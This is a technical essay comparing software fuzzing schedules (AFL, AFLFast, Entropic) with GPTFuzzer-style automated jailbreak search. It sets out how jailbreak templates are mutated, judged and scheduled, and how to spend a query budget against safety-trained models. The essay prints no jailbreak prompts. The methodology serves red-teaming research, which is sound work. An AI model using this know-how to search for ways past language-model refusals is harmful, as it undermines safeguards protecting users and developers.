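# What software fuzzing teaches about allocating effort in automated jailbreak search

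## How a fuzzer and an automated jailbreak search work

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool runs a program, called the target, on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and co-workers used "fuzz" for a tool that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft have since made fuzzing part of how they develop software.

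In 2023 researchers applied fuzzing to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce the forbidden content anyway. Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, so researchers built programs that alter known jailbreaks, try the altered versions on a model and build on the ones that work. In both fuzzing and jailbreak search, every attempt uses time and computing power and most attempts achieve nothing, so the program needs a rule for choosing which inputs to spend more attempts on. Fuzzing researchers have been working on such rules for about twenty years. How much of their advice a jailbreak search can use depends on how similar the two searches are, and in one respect they are nearly opposite.

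### The AFL loop

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, is a fuzzer that Michal Zalewski wrote, and it is the one that the jailbreak researchers copied. A campaign, meaning one complete run with a fixed budget, begins with a few starting seeds. For an image library these might be some small valid image files. AFL puts them in a queue, and the whole set of seeds in the queue at a given moment is the corpus. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, write the loop out as an algorithm, which in words goes like this:

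1. Choose a seed. AFL works through the queue in order and returns to the top when it reaches the end. It mostly passes over seeds that are not "favourites", a favourite being the smallest and fastest input for at least one transition in the code.
2. Assign the seed its energy, the number of new inputs to make from it on this visit. AFL computes the figure from the seed's running time, its coverage and the time of its discovery.
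3. Make the new inputs, or mutants. AFL's mutation operators flip bits, add or subtract small numbers, write in boundary values, and insert or delete blocks of bytes.
4. Run the target on each mutant.
5. If the target crashes, save the mutant in a separate set of crashing inputs.
6. If the target does not crash but the mutant exercised something new, add the mutant to the queue as a seed. Otherwise throw it away.

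The rule for step 1 is called seed scheduling, and the rule for step 2 is called the power schedule. *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, uses "energy" differently, to mean the chance that the fuzzer picks a seed at all. Over a long campaign this makes little difference, because in either sense more energy gives a seed a larger share of the mutants.

### How AFL recognises something new

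Step 6 requires a record of which parts of the program an input exercised, which fuzzing researchers call coverage. AFL obtains it by instrumentation, inserting a few extra instructions at every branch point when a developer compiles the target. Each basic block (a stretch of code with no branching inside it) gets a random number as its identifier. When execution passes from block A to block B, the inserted code shifts A's identifier by one bit, combines it with B's using exclusive-or, and adds one to the byte at the resulting position in a 64-kilobyte array. The shift ensures that a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A are counted in different positions. After the run, the array shows which transitions took place and roughly how often.

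Transitions between blocks carry more information than a list of the blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks but share only one transition, from A to B. *Technical Details*, written by AFL's author and now hosted by the successor project AFL++, says this matters because security holes come more often from unexpected transitions than from merely reaching a new block.

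AFL sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 therefore doesn't count as new, but a block that runs twice does if it had always run once before. AFL discards a mutant that produces no new transition and no new bucket, even if its overall route through the program is unique. A hash of the whole array identifies the input's path, and the schedules that count how often each path occurs rely on this hash. For speed, AFL keeps only an approximate record, in which different transitions can collide in the array. About 7% of transitions collide in a program with 10,000 branch points, and about 30% in one with 50,000.

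Zalewski measured how much this feedback helps by comparing several rules on GNU patch, a program that applies text edits, starting from a dummy text file. Blind mutation reached 265 transitions. Keeping mutants that reached new blocks raised this to 1,130, keeping those with new transitions raised it to 2,070, and the full AFL rule, which also uses counts, reached 2,597. In a second test, he started from a valid edit file and removed the random mutations, and the gap shrank to 1,409 transitions for blind mutation against 2,040 for AFL. These results come from one program and a single pass over the queue, and the two tests differ in their mutations as well as their seeds. Still, a smaller gap is to be expected, because a seed that already has the right structure leaves less to discover through feedback.

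Testers classify fuzzers by how much information they use about the target program. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program itself, typically by solving for an input that will drive execution down a chosen branch, but this analysis is slow. A grey-box fuzzer like AFL skips the heavy analysis and collects partial information that is quick to gather, such as coverage.

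A toy program in The Fuzzing Book shows how a fuzzer can use information about which code each input runs. The program crashes on any text that begins with "bad!", and it checks the four characters one at a time. A black-box fuzzer starting from the seed "good" made 30,000 inputs in about four seconds and never got past the first letter. It kept none of them, so it made every new input by altering "good" again. A greybox fuzzer with the same operators and the same number of inputs kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", which is one character away from the crash. None of these three inputs crashed the program, but each was only a few small changes from the next.

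### The GPTFuzzer loop

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer, modelled on AFL, that searches over jailbreak templates. A template is a jailbreak text with a slot into which any harmful question can be inserted. The seeds were 77 human-written templates from an earlier collection. Yu and colleagues left out templates that needed rewriting for each question and converted multi-turn ones into single prompts.

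In each iteration, GPTFuzzer picks one template from the pool and prompts a language model, ChatGPT in the experiments, to alter it. The five operators write a new template in a similar style, merge two templates, lengthen one, shorten one, or rephrase one, because flipping random bits in an English paragraph would mostly produce nonsense. GPTFuzzer then puts a question in the new template's slot, sends the prompt to the target model, and passes the response to a judge, a classifier that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a refusal. The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on responses they had labelled by hand. Only templates that succeed join the pool. The loop runs until the search uses up its query budget or meets its stopping condition.

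GPTFuzzer picks each template with a tree search built on a bandit algorithm, which is a rule for dividing trials among options whose success rates are unknown, balancing those that have worked well against those not yet tried. It makes one mutant per pick. In AFL's terms, every seed has a fixed energy of one and there is no power schedule, so only seed scheduling allocates effort.

| | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
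|---|---|---|
| Input | A file or string of bytes | A template with a question in its slot |
| Mutation operator | Bit flips, small arithmetic, boundary values, inserting and deleting blocks | A language model that imitates, merges, lengthens, shortens or rephrases templates |
| Feedback | Code transitions and rough counts from every run | The judge's verdict, or the share of questions jailbroken |
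| Failure signal | A crash | A response that the judge labels a jailbreak |
| What joins the corpus | Mutants that did not crash and exercised something new | Mutants that produced at least one jailbreak |
| Cost of one trial | One program run, ideally under two milliseconds | A full response from the target and a pass by the judge, plus a language-model call for each new template |

### What each search keeps

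Apart from the starting seeds, AFL's corpus contains only inputs that did not make the target fail, while GPTFuzzer adds only inputs that did. Yu and colleagues blur this difference in their account of fuzzing, where they describe adding crashing inputs to the seed pool along with inputs that find a new path. In the algorithm that Böhme and colleagues give, crashing inputs go into a separate set and the loop never mutates them again.

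AFL has a mode that resembles GPTFuzzer, which AFL++ calls crash exploration. To explore the behavior around a known bug, an engineer supplies an input that already crashes the target, and the fuzzer mutates it, discarding every mutant that doesn't crash the target. GPTFuzzer's rule for keeping seeds is closer to this than to AFL's ordinary search. So is its starting point, since all but three of its 77 initial templates already worked against ChatGPT on at least one question.

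The search has trouble with a target that refuses nearly everything. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLM-Fuzzer*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that the tool has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuronFuzz* that when a strongly aligned model refuses most mutants, the refused mutants all get the same failure label, so the search has no way to identify which ones nearly succeeded. They argue that a bigger budget does not fix this, because the extra queries return the same uninformative label. Their remedy reads the model's internal activity, which makes it a white-box method.

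When Yu and colleagues labelled their data, they distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which the model takes on the role that the template proposes but withholds the forbidden content. The judge scores both as 0, so the search can't use this distinction. A rule like AFL's might have kept the templates that produced partial refusals, at least long enough to find out whether templates mutated from them succeed more often.

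How much the lack of stepping stones hurts depends on how the campaign is set up. In multi-question campaigns, GPTFuzzer tries each new template on 100 questions, keeps it if it works on at least one, and rewards it based on the share it jailbreaks. Partial progress therefore counts, since a template that works on three questions can be the ancestor of one that works on sixty. A single-question campaign stops at the first success, so the pool cannot grow during the search. Every mutant is one operation away from a human-written template, and every reward is zero until the run ends. The search therefore works like the textbook's black-box fuzzer, except that it starts from up to 77 seeds instead of "good".

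### The difference in scale

AFL often makes about 80,000 mutants from one seed, which takes about a minute according to Böhme and colleagues. The multi-question campaign in Yu and colleagues had a budget of 50,000 queries and used 100 per template, so it tested 500 templates. (The 2024 paper's results mention "50,000 mutations", but its set-up gives 50,000 as the query budget, again with 100 prompts per template.) Spread evenly over 77 starting seeds, 500 templates come to six or seven mutants per seed for the entire campaign. In one visit to a single seed, AFL often makes about 160 times as many mutants as the whole campaign tested.

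Time limits automated jailbreak search more than money does. Yu and colleagues report that jailbreaking one question on a GPT-3.5 model took on average about 225 queries and 64,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), at a cost of about $0.048. *The afl-fuzz approach*, part of AFL++'s documentation, recommends more than 500 runs a second and warns that a job below 100 will probably take very long, even by the standards of fuzzing campaigns, which may last days or weeks. GPTFuzzer's judge, chosen partly for its speed, took 37 seconds to assess 1,540 responses one after another, or about 42 a second. GPT-4 took 87 minutes in the same role. Judging alone therefore keeps the search below 100 runs a second, and the target model also needs time to write each response.

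A single trial may also provide less information in a jailbreak search than in fuzzing. Most programs respond the same way each time to the same input, and AFL++ reports a stability score of 100% for most targets. A language model that samples its words at random may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. For this reason, Yu and colleagues switched to deterministic output when they measured how well the human-written templates worked.

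### Four lessons from fuzzing

Fuzzing research has four main pieces of advice to offer on the use of effort, and they depend on AFL's machinery to different degrees.

Böhme and colleagues observed that most mutants exercise the same few paths. They proposed a power schedule that generates more mutants from seeds on rarely exercised paths. AFL++ now offers several power schedules and lists "explore" as the default. A schedule that favors rare paths needs a count of how often each path has been exercised, and enough mutants for the counts to be meaningful.

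Anyone with a collection of files or templates can choose starting seeds by running campaigns from different subsets and comparing the results, whether or not the target reports coverage.

Corpus minimization cuts a corpus down to a small subset that keeps all its coverage. AFL does a quick version of this during the search when it selects its favourites, usually a set five to ten times smaller than the full queue. A companion tool, afl-cmin, discards the redundant files permanently. Without coverage, a jailbreak search has no obvious way to test which templates are redundant, so it would need another measure of what each seed contributes.

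Evaluation practice covers how long to run each search when comparing them, how many times to repeat the campaign, and what to count as a separate finding. Fuzzing papers count crashes, bugs or coverage. Jailbreak papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions the judge marks as jailbroken, or Success@K, the share jailbroken within K attempts. ASR alone leaves out how many attempts the search needed, and deciding how to allocate effort requires both figures.

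## Theory: fuzzing as a Markov chain, and whether the model fits language models

The advice to favour rarely exercised paths comes from a mathematical model of fuzzing that Böhme and colleagues first published in 2016 and later extended. They used it to build AFLFast, a modified version of AFL. The model gives a reason for each part of AFLFast's power schedule, so we can check whether each reason still holds when the target is a language model.

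### Paths as states

A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In this model the states are paths, and a move from path i to path j happens when mutating the seed for path i yields a mutant that exercises path j. The probability of that move is p_ij. A fuzzer can't mutate all its seeds at once, so it has to decide which seed to mutate next and how many mutants to generate from it.

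The standard illustration is a version of the "bad!" program that takes exactly four characters. The mutation operator picks one of the four positions at random and writes one of 256 characters there. Starting from "bill", a mutant gets one letter further only if the operator picks the second position and writes an "a". The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024, or 2^-10, and it is the same for every forward step. Returning to the start is much more likely, with a probability of nearly 1/4, because almost any change to the first letter loses the "b".

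Bell (2021), in the lecture notes *Lesson 10*, argues that a fuzzer can keep records of what it has tried without breaking the Markov chain's rule that history doesn't matter. The records affect which seed the fuzzer picks, but not the odds of reaching a given path from that seed.

A more serious difficulty is that two inputs can exercise the same path and still have different odds of reaching the next one. Böhme and colleagues deal with this by tying each discovered path to one seed in the corpus. Undiscovered paths have no seed, so for those they assume that moving from an undiscovered path to a discovered one is as likely as moving the other way, and that an undiscovered path has no undiscovered neighbours. The 2016 paper introduces both assumptions with the phrase "without loss of generality", which the extended version drops.

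Dropping the symmetry assumption was right, because transitions in the "bad!" program are far from symmetric. Suppose the fuzzer has discovered only the path for words that don't start with "b". The chance of moving from there to the "b" path is 2^-10, and the chance of moving back is about 255 times larger. If these were the only two paths, a walker following the real probabilities would spend 1/256 of its time on the "b" path, rather than the half that symmetry implies. The error lasts only until the fuzzer finds the "b" path, when the seed's real probabilities replace the assumed ones. It does little harm in practice, since AFLFast only counts mutants and never computes the chain.

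### How much energy a discovery needs

Let E be the expected number of mutants that a fuzzer must make from the seed for path i before one of them exercises path j. The first mutant costs one attempt. With probability 1 − p_ij it misses, and the fuzzer then faces the same expected wait again. So

E = 1 + (1 − p_ij) × E, which gives E = 1/p_ij.

For one step of the "bad!" program, this comes to 1,024 mutants. Böhme and colleagues treat 1/p_ij as the right amount of energy for the seed, since with less the fuzzer will probably miss the new path, and any more is wasted. But 1/p_ij is an average, so a fuzzer that makes exactly 1,024 mutants, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the path, finds it only about 63% of the time.

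Nobody knows p_ij in advance, so a fuzzer can't assign each seed the ideal number of inputs from the start. AFLFast generates a few inputs from a seed at first and more each time it picks that seed again, so the number approaches 1/p_ij from below.

### Why most mutants land on a few common paths

If a walker walks for long enough, the share of time it spends on each path usually settles to a fixed value. These shares make up the chain's stationary distribution. If π_j is the share for path j, then π_j = Σ π_i p_ij, summed over all paths i. The share of time spent on a path equals the total flow into it from every path, including itself. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, ranks web pages in a similar way, with pages as the states and links as the moves.

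Fuzzing spreads its mutants extremely unevenly across a program's paths. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a program file. About 30% of the paths received a single mutant each, while 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. The paths that receive the most mutants often belong to invalid inputs, which the program rejects early and in much the same way. Valid inputs are rarer, and nearly every one makes the program do something different.

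The benefit of starting from a good seed can fade within a few mutations. Böhme and colleagues give made-up but reasonable figures for an image library: mutating a valid image might produce a rejected file 90% of the time, and mutating an invalid one 99.999% of the time. If "valid" and "rejected" were the only two states, a walker that began on a valid image would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being on one after three steps. In the long run, the chance would fall to about 1 in 90,000, wherever the walker began. Mathematicians call a chain rapidly mixing when its starting point stops mattering this soon.

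AFL's original schedule compensates for rapid mixing by generating many inputs from every seed. This makes sense at the beginning, when the seeds are valid files chosen by a person and similar inputs are worth finding. Later the corpus fills up with seeds that exercise common paths, and AFL still generates just as many inputs from each of them.

### The schedules

Every schedule that Böhme and colleagues compare starts from AFL's own estimate of what a seed deserves. The two constant schedules use no counts. The other four adjust the estimate according to how often the fuzzer has chosen the seed and how many mutants have exercised its path. The formulas use these symbols:

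- α(i) is the energy that AFL would assign to the seed for path i.
- β is a constant greater than 1 that reduces this energy.
- s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed.
- f(i) is the number of mutants, from any seed, that have exercised path i.
- μ is the average of f(i) over all discovered paths.
- M is a cap on the energy for one visit, about 160,000 mutants in AFL.

| Schedule | Energy for the next visit |
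|---|---|
| Constant, high ("exploit", AFL's original) | α(i) |
| Constant, low ("explore") | α(i) / β |
| Cut-off exponential | 0 if f(i) > μ; otherwise the smaller of (α(i) / β) × 2^s(i) and M |
| Exponential ("FAST", used in AFLFast) | the smaller of (α(i) / β) × 2^s(i) / f(i) and M |
| Linear | the smaller of (α(i) / β) × s(i) / f(i) and M |
| Quadratic | the smaller of (α(i) / β) × s(i)² / f(i) and M |

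The factor 2^s(i) doubles a seed's allowance at each visit. If α(i)/β is 1, the allowance reaches the cap after eighteen doublings. Dividing by f(i) steers effort towards rare paths, because f(i) divided by the total number of mutants estimates how often the fuzzer hits path i. After ten visits under FAST, a seed whose path has received 4 mutants gets 256 times the base allowance, and one whose path has received 1,024 gets the base allowance.

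The cut-off version skips a seed while its path has been exercised by more mutants than average, and resumes fuzzing it once the average has risen past that path's count. A few very busy paths pull the average up, so the cut-off affects few seeds. In the nm run the mean was 1,288 mutants per path, so at most about a tenth of the paths were above it.

The linear and quadratic formulas, taken literally, give a new seed no energy because s(i) is zero on the first visit. An implementation has to set a minimum energy, and Bell's notes mention one for FAST.

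AFLFast also changes the order of the queue. It first picks the seeds it has chosen least often, and among those, the ones on the rarest paths. It still picks each seed at most once per pass, so the new order moves promising seeds earlier without changing which seeds have been picked by the end of the pass.

The low constant schedule uses neither count. Zalewski added it to AFL after reading the paper, by cutting the time spent on each seed by a factor of 20. This schedule and AFL's original are the only two in the table that work without modification in a search that cannot observe paths.

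### The "bad!" program under three schedules

Suppose AFL makes 2^16 (65,536) mutants from every seed it visits. The first seed is a random word, which almost certainly doesn't begin with "b". Several of its mutants will, and AFL keeps one as a new seed, but AFL finishes all 65,536 mutants before moving on. The same happens for each of the next three letters. AFL therefore reaches the crash after about 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 inputs, which the paper rounds to 256,000 by counting in units of 1,024.

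The cut-off exponential schedule, with α(i)/β set to 1, makes 1 mutant on the first visit, 2 on the second, and keeps doubling up to 512 on the tenth. These add up to 1,023, almost exactly the number one step is expected to need. Once a mutant beginning with "b" joins the corpus, more inputs than average have followed the old seed's path, so the schedule drops that seed and starts doubling on the new one. Four steps take about 4,000 inputs, a 64th of what the constant schedule used. Generating random four-character words would take about 4.3 billion.

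Most of the saving comes from not generating too many mutants per visit, and a smaller constant achieves much of it too. In another of the paper's examples, the fuzzer starts from "ball" and makes 512 mutants per visit. It finds the crash on the eleventh visit, after 5,632 inputs, against an expected minimum of 2,048 for the two letters still missing. Nearly half of those inputs followed the path for words that don't start with "b", and the seed one letter away from the crash got only two of the eleven visits. The small constant still wastes effort, but by a factor of about three, compared with 64 for the large one.

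All these figures are based on average waits, but real campaigns on the same program would differ widely in length. A fuzzer that made exactly 1,023 mutants for each of the four steps would complete all four only about 16% of the time.

### Faster search, same reach

AFLFast changes AFL's schedule but uses the same mutation operators, so every p_ij is unchanged. Böhme and colleagues conclude that both tools can expose the same vulnerabilities and that AFLFast only exposes them sooner.

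This is true of a campaign with no query limit. Under a fixed budget, a faster search also finds more jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues allowed GPTFuzzer 500 queries per question in their single-question campaigns, so a question whose first successful template would have come at query 900 counts as a failure. A schedule could therefore raise the attack success rate without making any new jailbreak reachable.

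A search needs different operators or different starting seeds to widen its reach, and changing the schedule would not be enough. Yu and colleagues list among GPTFuzzer's limitations that its templates tend to share expressions and structures with the human-written ones, and that it has difficulty finding new patterns of attack.

### Entropic: energy as information

Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, start from a different question: how much does the fuzzer learn from each mutant? They borrow their vocabulary from ecology. A species is any behaviour that a run can show, such as taking a particular branch a particular number of times, and fuzzing is like sampling animals in an unfamiliar forest. If species i turns up with probability p_i, Shannon's entropy

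H = −Σ p_i log p_i

measures the average information in one sample. They explain it with urns of coloured balls. An urn with three quarters white balls and one quarter black has an entropy of 0.56. An even split gives 0.69, and an urn with three colours in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives 1.04. Entropy is higher when there are more colours and when no single colour dominates.

Their main theorem connects entropy with the speed of discovery. Let Δ(n) be the expected number of new species that the fuzzer finds with input n + 1. If each input belongs to one species, then H equals the sum of Δ(n)/n over all n from 1 upwards. Species i adds p_i(1 − p_i)^n to Δ(n), because the fuzzer has to miss it n times and then hit it. Dividing by n and summing gives −p_i log p_i, which is the species' term in H. The division gives early discoveries more weight, so high entropy means that the fuzzer finds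 species early. Without it, the sum would count discoveries regardless of when they happened. A real run takes many branches and so belongs to many species. In that case, the theorem first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Entropic, the schedule built on this theorem, computes an entropy for each seed from the species that its mutants have shown. Seeds with higher entropy get more energy, which here means a higher chance of being picked, as in The Fuzzing Book. A new seed has no mutants, so its estimated entropy was zero and the fuzzer would never have picked it. Böhme, Manès and Cha solved this by adding one to every count, which gives an untried seed the highest possible entropy until evidence lowers it. All the seeds also scored nearly the same, because species that appear in every run dominated the estimates, so Entropic now counts only species that are rare across the whole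 campaign.

Both AFLFast and Entropic direct effort towards seeds with unusual results. AFLFast does this based on how rare the seed's own path is, whereas Entropic uses the variety among the seed's mutants. Entropic has become the default schedule in LibFuzzer, a widely used Google fuzzer, according to a 2023 reprint of the paper with an introduction by Fraser.

### What would count as a path in a language model

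AFLFast's frequency counts require the fuzzer to observe a path for every mutant. A jailbreak search that sees only text and a judge's verdict could treat the two verdicts, refused and jailbroken, as paths. But f(i) would then be useless for ranking the templates that GPTFuzzer adds to its pool. It adds a template only if it succeeds, so all the added templates are on the "jailbroken" path and have the same count, and dividing by f(i) reduces their energy equally. The cut-off rule also fails, because as long as successes are rarer than refusals, the "jailbroken" path has a below-average count and the rule never drops a successful template.

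At the other extreme, a search could count every distinct response as its own path. The reprint of the Entropic paper suggests something like this for programs without coverage, citing earlier research in which the number of unique outputs was about as good a measure of a test suite as code coverage. But a language model that samples its words at random rarely writes the same several paragraphs twice. Nearly every path would have a count of one, so the counts would again not help the search choose between templates. AFL has a milder form of this problem with loops, which it handles by grouping hit counts into eight buckets. A jailbreak search would need to group responses into buckets that are coarse enough to recur but fine enough to separate one kind of refusal from another.

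Even with good buckets, someone would have to show that rare responses are worth pursuing. In software, the argument is that rare paths tend to come from valid inputs, which get deeper into the program. Bell adds the necessary assumption that bugs are scattered randomly through the code, so a fuzzer that explores more code will find more bugs. For language models, the corresponding claim would be that a template that draws an unusual refusal is closer to a jailbreak than one that draws the standard refusal. This is plausible for partial refusals, but a response can also be unusual because the template confused the model, and mutating that template further may not bring it closer to a jailbreak.

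Entropic would run into the same trouble. On a model that refuses nearly everything, refusal is the common species, and Entropic's rarity rule would remove it from the count. If nothing else has occurred, Entropic can't rank the seeds. *FOX* (She, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar breakdown in software fuzzing, where schedulers often end up taking the seeds in turn as new coverage becomes scarce. Their fuzzer avoids this by measuring how close an input came to switching a branch, which gives credit for near misses.

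### Stable odds and repeatable answers

The formula E = 1/p_ij works only if p_ij stays the same from one attempt to the next. This is a safe assumption for ordinary fuzzers. Böhme, Manès and Cha prove it for any seed whose mutants come from a fixed set of operators applied at random positions. In contrast to that proof, She and colleagues state it as an assumption, arguing that it holds for AFL++ because AFL++ applies random operators without regard to the branches they might switch.

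*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats fuzzing as an adversarial bandit problem, in which the payoffs can change over time. According to *HyperGo* (2023), *EcoFuzz* assumes that the chance of finding new paths falls as coverage grows. *HyperGo* itself uses fixed odds, on the grounds that the difficulty of satisfying a branch condition doesn't change. The two views are compatible, because the odds of hitting a particular path can stay constant while the number of paths that still count as new shrinks. The issue doesn't arise in a single-question jailbreak campaign, which needs only one success.

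GPTFuzzer's operators mostly meet the requirement. The instructions to the mutating model are fixed, and the model samples its words at random (Yu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 1.0), so repeated calls on one template draw from the same distribution. The exception is the operator that merges two templates, because its results depend on which other templates are in the pool, and the pool changes during the search. A search that retrained its mutating model on earlier successes would break the requirement altogether, since its old counts would come from operators it no longer uses.

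The target can change too. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 but failed on an updated version. Testers can prevent this if they run a private copy of the model, but not if they use a provider's service. Yu and colleagues also warn that a provider may block a user who sends too many queries. The chance of success would then depend on the number of earlier attempts, and a Markov chain excludes that kind of memory.

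AFL checks repeatability by running each new seed several times to see whether it always takes the same path, and AFL++ recommends countermeasures when its stability score drops below 90% or 80%. A language model that samples its responses would often fail such a test. The theory's expected wait of 1/p_ij still holds if p_ij is the chance that one attempt produces one success, including the randomness of the response. But it is harder to decide which templates to keep, since one success is weak evidence that a template works reliably.

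The judge's mistakes make this worse when jailbreaks are rare. On Yu and colleagues' validation data, their judge recognised 94% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other responses. If one mutant in 1,000 truly succeeded on a target, those error rates would produce about one correct report and 27 false ones per 1,000 mutants. A single-question campaign that stops at the first reported success would end after about 36 queries on average, nearly always with a template that doesn't work. The real rate of false reports on such a target may well be lower, because the validation responses came from a model that the templates often jailbroke, and a flat refusal is easier to recognise than a borderline answer. Still, a program crash rarely leaves this kind of doubt. Re-running each reported success and checking the result with a second judge would add only about 28 trials per 1,000.

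### A budget of 500 mutants

Entropic's fuzzer runs its target between 10,000 and 100,000 times a second. At the slower of these speeds, GPTFuzzer's 500 queries would last a twentieth of a second. To see what this does to an exponential schedule, take the 77 human-written templates as seeds, give each one mutant on the first pass, and double the allowance on every later pass:

| Pass | Mutants per seed | Mutants in this pass | Running total |
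|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 2 | 2 | 154 | 231 |
| 3 | 4 | 308 | 539 |

The budget runs out during the third pass, after 67 seeds have had their four mutants, so no seed gets more than 7 in the whole campaign. A mutation with odds of one in a thousand needs about 1,000 attempts. Giving every seed 1,023 mutants, as the first seed gets in the "bad!" example, would take 78,771 mutants in total, about as many as AFL often makes from a single seed in one visit.

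This example leaves out the division by f(i) because the search has no paths to count. It also ignores α(i) and any templates added to the pool during the search. Dividing by f(i) would shift mutants from some seeds to others without increasing the total.

Whether the shortage matters depends on how the chances are spread among the seeds. If each of the 77 templates had the same one-in-a-thousand chance per mutant, 500 mutants would succeed about 39% of the time under any schedule. If only one template had that chance and the rest had none, the doubling schedule would succeed at most 0.7% of the time. Putting all 500 mutants on the right template would raise this to 39%, but the search cannot identify that template. Higher success rates make the seeds only a little easier to tell apart, because a template whose mutants succeed one time in ten will still show no success in its first six mutants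 53% of the time.

One in a thousand may also be too pessimistic. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, on questions that had resisted every human-written template, GPTFuzzer with all 77 seeds needed about 178 queries on average. Under the doubling schedule, query 178 falls in the second pass, when no seed has had more than three mutants, so successes at that rate arrive before the doubling has much effect.

Entropic's estimates would be no better informed. Suppose the search could sort responses into 20 kinds. Entropic adds one to the count for each kind, so after six mutants from a template, it would compute entropy from 20 added counts and six real observations. The score would mostly reflect the starting assumption that every kind is equally likely.

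Bandit algorithms are designed for this situation, and they treat repeated failure in nearly the opposite way to AFLFast. UCB, one of the selection rules Yu and colleagues tested, scores each template by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks each time the search picks it, so the score of a template that keeps failing falls relative to the others. Under AFLFast's exponential factor, a seed that keeps failing gets twice as many mutants on its next turn, because its discovery may need more attempts than it has had so far. That is reasonable when another 1,000 attempts take a fraction of a second, but a search with 500 attempts for the whole campaign would usually do better to try another template.

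## Experiments on power schedules in software

The Markov chain model predicts that AFLFast finds the same bugs as AFL, only sooner. The first experiments found a large speed-up. Later experiments used more runs, more programs and better starting seeds. Most of them found a much smaller benefit, and in some, AFLFast's schedule performed worse than simpler rules.

### AFLFast against AFL

Böhme and colleagues tested AFLFast on six tools from GNU binutils, a collection of programs that read and analyse compiled software. The only seed was an empty file, so each fuzzer had to build something resembling a program file by mutation alone. They ran each fuzzer eight times per tool, for 24 hours on nm and for six hours on the others.

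On nm, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL on average, with speed-ups from 3.8 to 14.1 times. It also found three more that AFL missed in all eight runs, taking four to five and a half hours on average for each. The runs were too short to show whether AFL would eventually have found these three.

Among the other tools, AFLFast found about ten times as many unique crashes as AFL in c++filt, and 30 in objdump, where AFL found none. Neither fuzzer crashed the remaining three. AFL counts a crash as unique if its coverage is new, so one bug can produce many unique crashes. Team Codejitsu, which collaborated with Böhme and colleagues, ran both fuzzers on the 150 programs of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, it found seven errors that AFL missed,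 and AFL found four that AFLFast missed.

Böhme and colleagues also compared the schedules with one another over 24 hours. The low constant schedule led at first because it spends little time on each seed, but by the end it had fallen behind every schedule except AFL's original. The exponential schedule had found the most unique crashes, with the cut-off version close behind. Both had found about 50% more than the linear, quadratic and low constant schedules.

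Comparing AFLFast with AFL tests the exponential schedule together with three other changes, and the schedule accounts for only part of AFLFast's lead. AFLFast also reorders the queue and changes which seeds count as favourites. Adding both changes to the exponential schedule nearly doubled the number of unique crashes found in 24 hours, though the new order had no visible effect by itself. The third change delays AFL's deterministic stage, which applies a fixed list of mutations to each byte of a new seed. AFL runs this stage the first time it selects a seed, whereas AFLFast waits until the seed has been assigned enough energy to cover it.

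### Thirty runs and better seeds

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues compared the two fuzzers again, generally running each setting at least 30 times for 24 hours each. They used newer versions, and by then AFL had adopted some of AFLFast's ideas. They kept three of the binutils programs and added gif2png, which converts images, and FFmpeg, which processes video.

| Program | Starting seed | AFL, median crashes | AFLFast, median crashes | Statistically significant? |
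|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | Empty file | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
| nm | One small compiled program | 23 | 24 | No |
| objdump | Empty file | 6.5 | 29 | Yes |
| objdump | One small compiled program | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| cxxfilt | Empty file | 540.5 | 1,400 | Yes |
| cxxfilt | 16 random characters | 572.5 | 1,364 | Yes |
| gif2png | Empty file | 39 | 51 | No |
| FFmpeg | Empty file | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |
| FFmpeg | One generated video | 102 | 129 | Yes |

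The re-test confirms the original result on binutils when the seed is empty, but with a valid seed, AFLFast's lead disappears on nm and shrinks to a single crash on objdump. On nm, the choice of seed mattered far more than the choice of fuzzer. Replacing the empty file with a "hello world" program cut AFLFast's median crash count by 98%.

A plausible reason is that most mutants of an empty file are invalid, which creates the waste AFLFast was built to avoid. Starting from a valid program file creates less of this waste. The cxxfilt result fits this explanation, since AFLFast kept its lead when starting from 16 random characters, which give a fuzzer little more to work with than an empty file does. The FFmpeg result doesn't fit, because AFLFast was ahead there only with the valid video.

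The ranking of AFL and AFLFast can reverse as they run longer. With three sampled files as seeds on nm, no AFL run had found a crash after six hours, while the median AFLFast run had found four. After 24 hours, AFL had found 14 and AFLFast had found 8. Both differences were statistically significant. The theory is consistent with AFL catching up, but it doesn't explain why AFL would overtake AFLFast. By the end, AFLFast must have been using its mutants less productively than AFL, perhaps because it was assigning too little energy to seeds that needed more.

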